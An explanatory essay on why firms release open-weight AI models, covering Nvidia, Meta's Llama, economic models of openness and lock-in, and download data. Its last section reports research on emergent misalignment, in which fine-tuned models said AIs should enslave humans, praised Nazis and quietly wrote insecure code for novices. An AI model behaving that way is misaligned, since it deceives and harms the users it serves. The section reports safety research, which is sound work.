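A free product can also become the one that everybody learns first. Nvidia's example is CUDA, its system for programming its chips. Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006 when Nvidia's chief scientist visited and suggested he try it. He rewrote a piece of machine-learning code in about 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times as fast as his earlier version for an ordinary processor. Other researchers later used CUDA to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Nvidia hopes Nemotron will be useful to today's students in the same way. His interviewer, Nathan Lambert, suggested that Nvidia gains a great deal if researchers use its chips rather than AMD's. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomed competition but was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

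Catanzaro also credits that visit with his own involvement with Nvidia, which suggests that releasing things can help a company recruit, though this is only one anecdote. Researchers may well prefer an employer whose work they already use and that lets them publish, but Nvidia still paid Poolside billions of dollars in a deal that brought it 100 engineers.

Meta expected a lot of free work from engineers outside the company. To look for evidence of this after Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, Habibi tracked about 6,400 people who had contributed code to language-model research, excluding Meta's employees, and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. Activity among the language-model contributors rose by 40% to 140% relative to the others, depending on the period and the method.

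LLaMA probably caused only some of this increase. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and the whole field was growing. Habibi also identified the researchers from a list of papers he retrieved in January 2024, so some of them may have started working on language models during 2023 and would have been busy that year anyway. When he counted only changes to public code, the increase was clear among academics but not among people in industry. Meta profits from this activity only if it can use the results.

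Releasing a model can also limit what rivals charge. Suppose a customer would get $100 a month of value from the best closed model and $60 from the best free one. The closed model's owner can't charge more than $40. If somebody releases a free model worth $80, the limit falls to $20. In Habibi's theoretical model, the closed seller also keeps its price below the one that would bring in the most revenue today, because the customers it loses help to improve the open model.

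Lower prices hurt everyone who sells models, so this strategy makes sense mainly for a company that buys AI or competes in other markets with companies that depend on selling it. Skeptics suspected Meta of this strategy in 2024. Companies that release weights don't usually give it as a reason. Habibi's result concerns how the closed seller responds, so it isn't evidence that anyone has released a model for this purpose.

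Finally, a company can charge customers for the convenience of not running the model themselves. IBM lets anyone download its Granite models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and charges by usage to run some of them on its own service, watsonx.ai. Alibaba does much the same with Qwen3-32B. Both examples come from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), a paper on how open a developer should make a model when it also sells access to it and expects a competitor.

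### A developer, a customer and a rival

Their mathematical model covers two periods. In the first, a developer supplies an AI model to a company that builds an application, such as a coding assistant. In the second, a rival offers the company another model, and the company either stays with the developer or switches.

The developer first chooses a licence fee and a level of openness. The customer pays the licence fee, *w*, for each unit of use of the developer's own service, not for downloading the weights. Openness, *η*, measures how much the developer does to make its model easier to inspect, adapt and build into a product. Publishing the weights raises *η*, as do good documentation, fine-tuning tools and generous licence terms.

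The customer then decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues choose their units so that *Q* is also the quality of the finished application. Someone who uses the application for *α* units gets a benefit of *Qα* − *α*²/2, which is largest when *α* = *Q*, so *Q* also measures usage. The customer earns *θ* per unit of use and keeps *θ* − *w*.

The learning parameter, *k*, measures how much the customer's experience with a model family lowers the cost of later adapting it. As people use the application, the customer's staff learn where the model fails, how to test it and which adjustments work. If *k* is zero, this knowledge saves the customer nothing in the second period.

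Adapting a model costs the customer one of these amounts:

- In the first period: *cQ*₁² / (1 + *η*₁)
- In the second period, if it switches to the rival: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*ᵣ)]
- In the second period, if it stays: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*₂)]

Here *c* sets the general level of costs, *η*₁ and *η*₂ are the developer's openness in each period, and *η*ᵣ is the rival's. The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the last. Most of the cost is people's time. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a round of fine-tuning a small Llama model used about $3 of computing but required a lot of engineering work.

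The developer's early openness, *η*₁, also lowers the cost of switching to the rival. For example, DeepSeek built one of its R1 models on Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had released openly, and kept the same architecture. A company that had set up fine-tuning tools for Qwen could use them for DeepSeek's model too.

To see when the customer stays, let *D* be the denominator of the cost. The customer's profit in any period is then (*θ* − *w*)*Q* − *cQ*²/*D*, which reaches its maximum of *D*(*θ* − *w*)²/4*c* when *Q* = *D*(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*. If the two fees are equal, the customer chooses the model with the larger *D*.

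There is no third period in which openness could help a competitor, so in the second period both suppliers choose as much of it as possible. The rival charges a low fee, and the developer has to match it to have any chance of keeping the customer. The fees and the second-period openness therefore cancel, and the customer stays if:

1 + *kQ*₁ ≥ 1 + *η*₁, or simply *kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

The customer's experience has to be worth at least as much to it as the help that the developer's openness gives to the rival.

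More openness also encourages the customer to use the model, which builds experience. But it doesn't build enough. First-period usage is *Q*₁ = (1 + *η*₁)(*θ* − *w*₁)/2*c*, and putting this into the condition gives the most openness that the developer can offer without losing the customer:

*η*₁ ≤ *k*(*θ* − *w*₁) / [2*c* − *k*(*θ* − *w*₁)]

A lower fee raises this limit, because it increases usage without giving the rival anything directly.

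### Why openness falls and then rises

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, a maximum openness of 1.5, and a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5. Once the developer has picked a fee and decided whether to keep the customer, more openness never reduces its profit, so it should be as open as that plan allows. This leaves three plans to compare.

In the plan called Harvest, the developer charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave. Usage in the first period is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, so the developer earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81. It earns nothing in the second period because the customer has left, so the strength of learning doesn't affect its earnings.

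In Defend, the developer keeps the high fee but limits openness. If *k* = 0.21, the limit is 0.525/1.475, or about 0.36. First-period usage is only 1.69, from which the developer earns 4.24. The customer stays, and the developer earns another 3.81 from its usage of 7.63 at the low fee, for a total of 8.05.

In Dominate, the developer charges the low fee from the start. If *k* = 0.25, it can raise openness to 1.125/0.875, or about 1.29. It earns only 2.57 in the first period, despite usage of 5.14. In the second period, it earns 6.43 on usage of 12.86, for a total of 9.00.

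The table gives the developer's profit from each plan, with the openness in brackets and the best plan in bold.

| Learning, *k* | Harvest: high fee, customer leaves | Defend: high fee, customer stays | Dominate: low fee, customer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** (1.50) | 6.79 (0.14) | 5.08 (0.29) |
| 0.21 | 7.81 (1.50) | **8.05** (0.36) | 7.46 (0.90) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 (1.50) | 8.64 (0.45) | **9.00** (1.29) |

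When learning is weak (low *k*), the developer opens the model fully, because it could keep the customer only by making the model much harder to adapt, which would lose more revenue now than it gained later. Once *k* passes about 0.192, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.32. As *k* rises further, learning helps more to keep the customer, so the developer can gradually open the model again. At about 0.237, cutting the fee also becomes worthwhile. The extra usage builds so much experience that openness can jump from 0.42 to 1.14, and it approaches 1.5 as *k* nears 0.267, the largest value the analysis covers.

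The developer's gains from switching plans are small. At *k* = 0.21, Defend earns it only 0.24 (3%) more than Harvest, so a modest change in costs or prices could reverse the choice. The choice matters much more to the customer, whose profit over the two periods, by the same formulas, is about 35.5 under Harvest and 19.3 under Defend. With Dominate at *k* = 0.25, the customer makes about 40.5, more than it would with full openness at the high fee. In this example, customers are worse off when a developer keeps them by restricting openness, but not when it keeps them with a low price.

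This complicates the case for a law that requires openness. At *k* = 0.25, a full-openness rule would make the developer give up on keeping the customer and raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer would then put less effort into the application at first (3.13 instead of 5.14), even though the model had become easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when this early loss outweighs the later gain from an easier switch to the rival. Working through their formulas with these numbers gives a trap only for *k* between about 0.257 and 0.267, so at 0.25 the rule would still do more good than harm.

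Xu and colleagues don't estimate *k* for any real product. They suggest measuring it by randomly assigning application teams to different amounts of work with one model, then giving all the teams a new task with the same quality target. If the task took inexperienced teams 24 days and experienced ones 20, the ratio would be 1.2, and *k* multiplied by the amount of experience would be 0.2. Giving similar teams the same task on a competitor's model would show how much of the experience carries over. Until someone does this, customers can infer little about a company's plans from its high openness, because a developer may choose high openness whether it expects to lose customers or keep them.

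### Freedom to leave, and reasons to stay

In two of the three plans above, the developer earns its return because customers stay, even though companies that support open weights promise them that they will be free to leave. Xu and colleagues point out that the signatories of the July 2026 open letter listed avoiding lock-in among the benefits, along with control over the knowledge that customers build up. Nvidia makes a similar promise with its slogan about owning your own intelligence.

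The promise is partly true, since a customer that has the weights can keep using them, or move them to another host, whatever the developer does. But a customer that has spent a year writing tests for one model family, building software around its quirks and training staff to deal with its mistakes may have to redo much of that work if it switches to another. That makes switching harder even if no contract forces the customer to stay and the developer does nothing to keep it.

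How hard it is to switch depends on how much of this experience is useful elsewhere. If all of it helped equally with the rival's model, the learning terms would cancel, and the developer would lose the customer by offering any openness. Shared tools make more of the experience transferable. Xu and colleagues mention LlamaFactory, a free program that fine-tunes more than 100 language models through a common set of modules. A customer that builds its tests and tools to work with several model families is less tied to its supplier, though it may get less out of each model.

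Customers can also keep using a model but stop paying its developer. Someone with years of experience with Qwen can download the weights and run them on another company's cloud, where that experience still applies but Alibaba earns nothing. Xu and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the customer buys access from the developer. If another host offered the same weights for less than 2.5, a developer could not choose full openness and still charge the high fee. Open weights therefore make lock-in to a model family less valuable to the developer, unless its service is better or cheaper than others or its licence restricts competing hosts. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open restricts larger hosts.

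Nvidia depends less on customers' loyalty to a model, because it needs them to keep using its hardware. A customer can move from Nemotron to Qwen and still buy Nvidia's chips, and the customer's experience with CUDA is a reason to do so. Nvidia can therefore sincerely encourage people to change models as often as they like.

### When a firm does best to open its model

Before 2026, Meta sold no access to its models, so none of this applies to it. In the model of Xu and colleagues, if both fees are zero, the developer earns nothing at any level of openness and has no reason to prefer one level to another. Habibi considers a firm more like Meta. The firm owns some of the applications that could use a language model, and it earns money when a better model improves them.

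The firm has to choose between faster progress and immediate income. If it opens the model, everyone uses it for free, and the computing that outsiders put into it improves it for the next period. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell access to other companies, but only its own work improves the model. Outsiders meanwhile improve the best open alternative. With *q* for the model's present quality, and *K* for the computing that the firm and outsiders devote to it, quality in the next period is:

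- If open: *q* + *ψK*(firm) + *φK*(outsiders)
- If closed: *q* + *ψK*(firm)

The parameters *ψ* and *φ* measure how efficiently each group's work improves the model.

Habibi proves that if there is a quality at which opening a model and keeping it closed are worth the same to the firm, the firm will open any model below that quality and keep any better one closed. This is because a firm can't charge much for a model that is only slightly better than the best free one, so it gives up little by releasing it. With a large lead, it can charge more for access. In his simulations, a firm with a small lead would also want to strengthen the open-source community, while a firm with a large lead would want to weaken it, for example by lobbying for restrictions.

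He also compared 86 models with the best open model available when each came out. For every 10 points by which a model beat the open one on a 100-point test of general knowledge, its developer was 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release weights than other for-profit developers with similar models. These are correlations in a small sample that ends in the early years of the industry, but they are consistent with the theory.

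*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In its analysis, an open developer gives up its share of customers' revenue in return for a better reputation and lower running costs. As the AI model improves, the developer would give up more revenue by opening it, and usually prefers to keep it closed. The analysis includes no competing developer, so the decision depends on the AI model's own performance. In Habibi's data, performance made no difference once he had controlled for the lead over the best open model, which suggests that competition matters more.

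Habibi's threshold applies to a firm's lead over other open models, and his theory includes no closed competitors. A firm could therefore trail OpenAI and Anthropic by months and still be far ahead of every open model, in which case the theory would predict that it keeps its model closed. In practice, a firm behind the closed leaders often has only a small lead over the best open model, or none. Meta was in this position when it released Muse Spark Open, as the theory predicts, but it was probably also in this position when it kept the first Muse Spark closed, which the theory would not predict.

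Adding closed competitors would probably strengthen the connection. A company that trails them can't charge much for access, because customers who want the best model will pay someone else. Keeping the model closed is then less attractive, even if it is well ahead of the free alternatives. This may be why Moonshot, a small company that mainly develops models, releases its flagship Kimi models. Habibi's theory otherwise struggles to explain that choice, because he predicts that firms with few applications of their own will sell access, since they gain little from a better model in their own products. He expects the same of very large firms, which do so much of the work themselves that outsiders add little, and the case for openness is strongest for firms in between.

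### What the models leave out

Habibi's account fits Meta before 2026 better than the model of Xu and colleagues. Meta had many products that could use AI and no revenue from selling access to lose, so keeping Llama closed was worth less to Meta than to the firm in Habibi's model. But his account depends on outsiders improving the model itself, which is much harder with Llama than with Linux. If *φ* is small enough, Habibi's firm never opens its AI model, even when that model is barely better than the free alternative. Much of what Meta hoped to get from outsiders was software that runs models faster and more cheaply, and neither theory includes that as a separate benefit.

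Neither theory covers a company like Nvidia, which earns money from chips whether its customers use Nemotron or a competitor's model. Xu and colleagues leave out revenue from other products and the cost of running servers, and they treat the quality of the underlying models as fixed. That last assumption is a serious limitation because better models come out every few months, and a customer may accept a great deal of retraining if the new model can do work that the old one couldn't.

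Xu and colleagues also assume that customers are short-sighted. Customers in their analysis choose how much to adapt a model based only on the current period's profit, so they never hold back for fear of becoming dependent. A real customer that remembered Meta's change of course in April 2026 might put less work into adapting the next Llama or Muse, or insist on tools that also work with other models. Less experience would then tie customers to Meta, and it would have to rely more on a low fee or a promise of continued releases to keep them.

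## What the adoption record shows about the payoff

Zuckerberg's 2024 plan would work only if developers kept choosing Llama. In August 2024, a month after Llama 3.1 came out, 44% of the new derivative models that Lambert and Brand counted on Hugging Face were based on Llama. Eighteen months later, Llama's share was 11% and Alibaba's Qwen had 69%.

### Llama's decline by three measures

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models, leaving out image generators and other specialised models. They record Hugging Face's download counters daily. Hugging Face also gave them monthly figures for the main developers back to November 2023, from which they removed suspicious spikes. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads. They also use OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models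 at many hosts.

| Measure | Llama | Leader | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, to March 2026 | 476 million | Qwen, 942 million | Whether anyone used the files. Test software that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies it once and serves millions of people adds one |
| Share of each month's new derivatives | 44% in August 2024, 11% in February 2026 | Qwen, 69% in February 2026 | Derivatives that companies keep private, and how much use each derivative gets |
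| Share of tokens among OpenRouter's top ten open models | 37.4% in January 2025, zero by August 2025 | DeepSeek, 31.1% in January 2026 | Models outside the top ten, and all use through other hosts or on people's own machines |

The zero in the last row means that no Llama model was in OpenRouter's top ten, so Llama may still have had some traffic there. Even so, the fall was steep and took only seven months.

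Llama's smaller share of derivatives does not prove that developers abandoned it. If developers uploaded four times as many derivatives in February 2026 as in August 2024, an 11% share of the later total would be the same number of derivatives as a 44% share of the earlier one. Newcomers might have started with Qwen.

Llama's downloads kept rising after Qwen overtook it in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026 Llama had gained another 152 million, although Meta had released no new version since April 2025. Qwen gained 617 million over the same six months.

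Most of Llama's remaining popularity comes from its older models. In May 2026, nearly two years after Llama 3.1's release, the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights still led their size classes in total downloads, and the largest version ranked second in its class. Neither Llama 4 model ranked in the top ten for its class.

Download totals also mostly reflect very small models. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. Meta hoped outsiders would make its large models cheaper to run, but hundreds of millions of downloads of small models are poor evidence that they did.

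### Where other counts agree

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to exclude automatic downloads from their counts. They had Hugging Face's full records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models of every kind. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads more than a year after a model's release, because old software keeps fetching models that nobody uses anymore. One of their examples is OPT-125M, a small Meta model that the serving program vLLM downloads automatically whenever its developers run tests. Some of Llama's recent downloads may also be automatic.

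For models released between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues put China's share of downloads at 17.1% and that of the United States at 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14%. No Meta account was among the top ten developers, but the figures exclude Meta's most popular release, Llama 3.1, which came out a month before the period began.

Lambert and Brand report a much larger lead for China, with 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. A year earlier, American models led by 177 million to 97 million. Much of the difference between the studies arises because Longpre and colleagues also count image and speech models, and credit a large share of downloads to individuals and online groups that repackage other people's models.

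Download totals for a single model family vary just as much. Using a public dashboard that accompanies that study, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025. That is more than Lambert and Brand found for all versions of Llama combined over more than two years. Qwen is still ahead in both counts, and its small Qwen2.5 models had more than 750 million downloads on the dashboard.

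Hugging Face's own reports support the trend in derivatives. By mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen and 27,000 on Llama, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Constellation Research quotes the summer 2026 report as giving 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times the number for Llama. The ratio had been 4.2 a year before. This small rise is roughly what one would expect from the monthly shares, because the ratio between running totals changes slowly even when Qwen gains about six new derivatives for each one that Llama gains. By the end of November Qwen had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

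Alibaba's own numbers are far higher. Fortune (2026) reported that the company claimed 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own site, ModelScope, which may account for some of the gap. Hugging Face counted 227 million downloads for Meta and 418 million for Google in 2026 up to mid-August.

Every count puts Qwen ahead of Llama from 2025 onward, and the counts differ mainly in the size of its lead. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them are based on Hugging Face's records. OpenRouter is the only separate source, and Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because its users are a narrow group and its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere.

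### American companies that use Chinese models

Download figures don't show who used a model or why. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) provides some evidence. The committees' Republican chairmen took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to trace. They attributed it to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best closed models, and concluded that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

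Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists coding and taking inventory among the three companies' other uses.

DoorDash used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work. Quartz (2026) reported on a post in which DoorDash's AI lab rated Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 above the Anthropic models it had used before, and said both cost less. In that case Kimi was competing with closed models, and Llama doesn't seem to have been a candidate.

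The price differences can be very large. 凤凰网 lists prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The cheaper model won a web-page design test in which each model had one attempt. Although the test was narrow, many companies also have narrow tasks for models to do.

The chairmen want Washington to discourage the use of Chinese models, and they chose three companies they knew were using them, so their report can't show how common the practice is. It is more useful on payoff. Bot Mutiny notes the report's finding that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba had won a large American customer but earned nothing directly from it.

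The chairmen think this will change. They say Chinese developers are running heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing, while they build up dependence abroad, and they point to the stricter terms in recent licences. If they are right, Qwen's lead over Llama is partly due to prices that a company without such support would find hard to match. But Llama was also free to download, so subsidies explain less about why users chose Qwen over Llama than about why they chose open models over closed ones. The subsidies could also have paid for more frequent and better releases.

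### What Meta got back

Most of the benefit from open models seems to go to the people who use them. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. On those figures, sellers of closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as sellers of open ones. Part of the difference is because many open models are smaller, but much of it is money that customers save.

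Toolmakers, hosting companies and chipmakers also gained. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, three groups that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Much of their work is quantisation, which means storing weights less precisely. A compressed copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, made by other outsiders, accounted for 1.0% of all downloads of recent models, and a copy of a small Qwen model in the same format accounted for 0.9%.

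Meta benefits when this work puts Llama within reach of more people, but so does every other developer whose models the same people convert. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer report. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face notes that many of Unsloth's models extend the Qwen ecosystem. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run Meta's first LLaMA, but people now also use it to run competitors' models, which makes Llama easier to replace.

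Meta gets a more direct return from tools that it can use itself. All seven serving programs that Meta named for Muse Spark Open started outside the company. They include Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Apple's MLX, Hugging Face's Transformers, and vLLM and SGLang, which came out of academic research. Several depend on PyTorch, so Meta had contributed to them indirectly.

It is hard to say how much of this Meta owes to releasing weights. SGLang and vLLM are free software, and by 2026 they had many other open models to support, so Meta could have used them for a closed Muse. A release adds outsiders' work on the particular model, such as an engineer at AMD finding a faster way to run it. Some of that work, such as getting the model to run on two Apple desktops, is of no use to Meta's data centres.

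If Meta spent $10 billion a year running models on AMD chips, the 3% gain in throughput that PyTorch reported would save it roughly $290 million a year on the same work. That saving would not count as a return on openness, because Meta's own engineers wrote the code. An outsider's improvement would count only if it worked on Meta's systems and Meta's staff would not soon have made it themselves.

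Meta's public statements only partly answer the question. The billions of dollars in savings that Zuckerberg mentioned in 2024 came from sharing server and data-centre designs, not from Llama. In July 2023 he told investors that large cloud companies reselling Llama ought to pay Meta part of the revenue, but that he did not expect this to be much in the near term. Meta did make such agreements. A court filing by authors suing Meta over its training data, unredacted in March 2025, describes Meta taking a percentage of what some hosts earned from Llama. His 2024 statement that selling access was not Meta's business model was therefore compatible with some income from it, though probably little compared with Meta's advertising revenue.

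Llama thus greatly benefited its users and companies that sell tools and computing. Meta probably saved engineering time, but we can't tell how much from the number of downloads or derivative models.

### Did Llama lose on quality, or was it easy to leave?

Developers may have left Llama because an open model creates little lock-in, because Meta's models were no longer good enough, or both. A better rival gives people a reason to leave, and how hard it is to switch affects how many leave and how soon.

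Open models can lose share quickly on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's share of tokens among the top open models fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% by January 2026, when a Xiaomi model released in December had 27.2%. Meta's collapse was therefore not unusual for that market. OpenRouter exists to make switching simple, and a customer there may need to change little more than the model's name in a request. A company that has adapted a model to its own work has much more to redo. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China estimate that replacing an embedded model can take months.

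The timing supports quality as the explanation. In Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Llama's share of tokens peaked the next month and then fell. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception, and a year later its models were missing from the download lists that Llama 3.1 still led. Llama 4 had the same developer as Llama 3.1 and a similar licence, so the difference in downloads is most likely due to the models themselves.

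OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is further evidence that a good model can succeed without an existing following, since OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model for years. To compare old and new releases fairly, Lambert and Brand divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. On this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 six months after its release, while DeepSeek V3.2, from a company with a much larger following, stayed below 1.

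Adoption depends on whether developers can find a model that suits their needs, as well as on benchmark quality. Llama's share of derivatives started to fall from its peak after August 2024, some months before Chinese models took the lead in Arena. Lambert and Brand trace the change to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released that September in sizes from half a billion weights to 72 billion. Someone fine-tuning a model on a single graphics card cares about the best small model, not the best overall. Llama 4's smallest model had 109 billion weights, so Meta offered these developers nothing new.

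There are also signs of some loyalty. Llama kept about a tenth of new derivatives through a year in which Meta released very little. Lambert expects Qwen's present advantage to last, and wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that it would take a year or more to unwind. theCUBE Research takes Llama as a warning that an installed base can be lost. Llama's record is closer to theCUBE's view, since any lock-in was enough to keep only a minority of developers through one disappointing generation and the long gap after it.

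Following the same developers over time would provide better evidence. Hugging Face can evidently tell users apart, since Longpre and colleagues could count one download per user per day. A researcher with those records could take the teams that fine-tuned Llama in 2024, see which model family each used for its next project, and compare them with similar-sized teams choosing a model for the first time in the same month. Both groups would face the same models at the same prices, so any extra preference for Llama among the experienced teams would measure lock-in.

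Suppose 10% of the newcomers chose Llama. If 12% of the experienced teams did too, their experience with Llama did little to keep them, and Meta could have retained them only by having the best model each time. If 40% did, lock-in was substantial, but Llama 4 was weak enough to drive most of them away anyway. The researcher would have to account for the possibility that teams picked Llama in 2024 for reasons that still applied, such as its licence or its strength in English. Hosting companies could run the same comparison on their billing records, which would cover private commercial use that Hugging Face can't track.

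## What outside researchers have found using downloadable weights

Llama earned Meta little money directly, but it became the open-weight model that researchers use most. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counts 15,126 papers that used one of Meta's open-weight models, compared with 8,788 for Alibaba's. These counts don't measure whether outsiders found anything the developer had missed, or whether they needed the weights to find it. Looking at particular discoveries helps answer both questions.

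The most useful finding is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. People with three kinds of access studied it within a few months of each other. Some outsiders could fine-tune a closed model through an API, others had the weights of open models, and OpenAI staff could examine GPT-4o's internals.

### How outsiders discovered emergent misalignment

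In November 2024, Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. They were testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. Through OpenAI's API, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment. The alignment score was odd because the examples contained only code, so the team asked the model ordinary open-ended questions. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and made dangerous suggestions to a bored user.

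The modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked because they brought out this behaviour, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Unmodified GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans (2025), the founder of Truthful AI, described how the team then ruled out some simpler explanations. When the team trained GPT-4o on the same requests with secure code, it did not become misaligned. It also stayed almost entirely normal when the users in the examples gave a reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching. A third version, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but seldom gave malicious answers to neutral questions. The insecure-code version gave such answers more often, yet still refused most harmful requests. The effect seems to depend on the assistant in the examples quietly harming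 a novice, since neither writing code nor losing safeguards explains it.

Betley and colleagues published their results in February 2025, with the code and data. They had also produced the effect in open-weight models, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and an open Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning that spring, the team repeated the experiment, and the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to about 60%, as Evans recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025).

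The researchers had to fine-tune a model to discover the effect, which doesn't appear otherwise, but they didn't need the weights. They discovered it about three months after OpenAI finished the version of GPT-4o later used to replicate the finding. Evans told AXRP that nobody had noticed the effect before, that AI researchers his team surveyed had not expected it, and that the original GPT-4 might well have shown it. If so, OpenAI's staff had about two years to find it first. This is good evidence that outsiders can find what a developer has missed, but the outsiders in this case worked on a closed model.

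### What the weights added

Researchers with access to weights could study the effect in detail. In June 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports caused more misalignment than insecure code had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's own study of the subject (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), summarises the team's work with open models. The team produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. A model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were still coherent. They also produced the effect by attaching a minimal add-on to just one of a model's grids of weights.

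Anna Soligo and others in the same group then looked for the cause inside such a model. They recorded its activations during aligned and misaligned answers, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. When they pushed a normal model's activations along that direction, it became misaligned. When they removed the direction from misaligned models, including ones trained on different data, the models behaved better. An ordinary API doesn't give researchers the access to activations that these experiments require. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, argued that models learn general misalignment more readily than the narrow kind.

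Researchers who control the training can also save copies of a model partway through. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved a copy every few steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by the eighth of 40 steps and was still aligned, but its alignment deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o but had no access to copies from partway through training, so they could only retrain it at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

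### What OpenAI found from the inside

OpenAI published its explanation in June 2025, the same month as the Imperial group. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

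They gave GPT-4o the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and measured how much the activity of each of 2.1 million features had changed. They took 1,000 promising features that had become more active and tested them by steering. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *d* is a feature's direction, steering replaces *h* with:

*h* + *αd*

A positive *α* strengthens the feature, and a negative one suppresses it. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In their account, a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on bad advice makes the malicious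 ones more active.

Some of this work depended on models that the public never had. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and found about as much misalignment as in the safety-trained version, so the effect isn't a by-product of that training. They also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers it produced itself, and it became misaligned too, although it had no malicious answers to copy. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature was already more active, even though the standard test still found no misaligned answers, so the feature might serve as an early warning.

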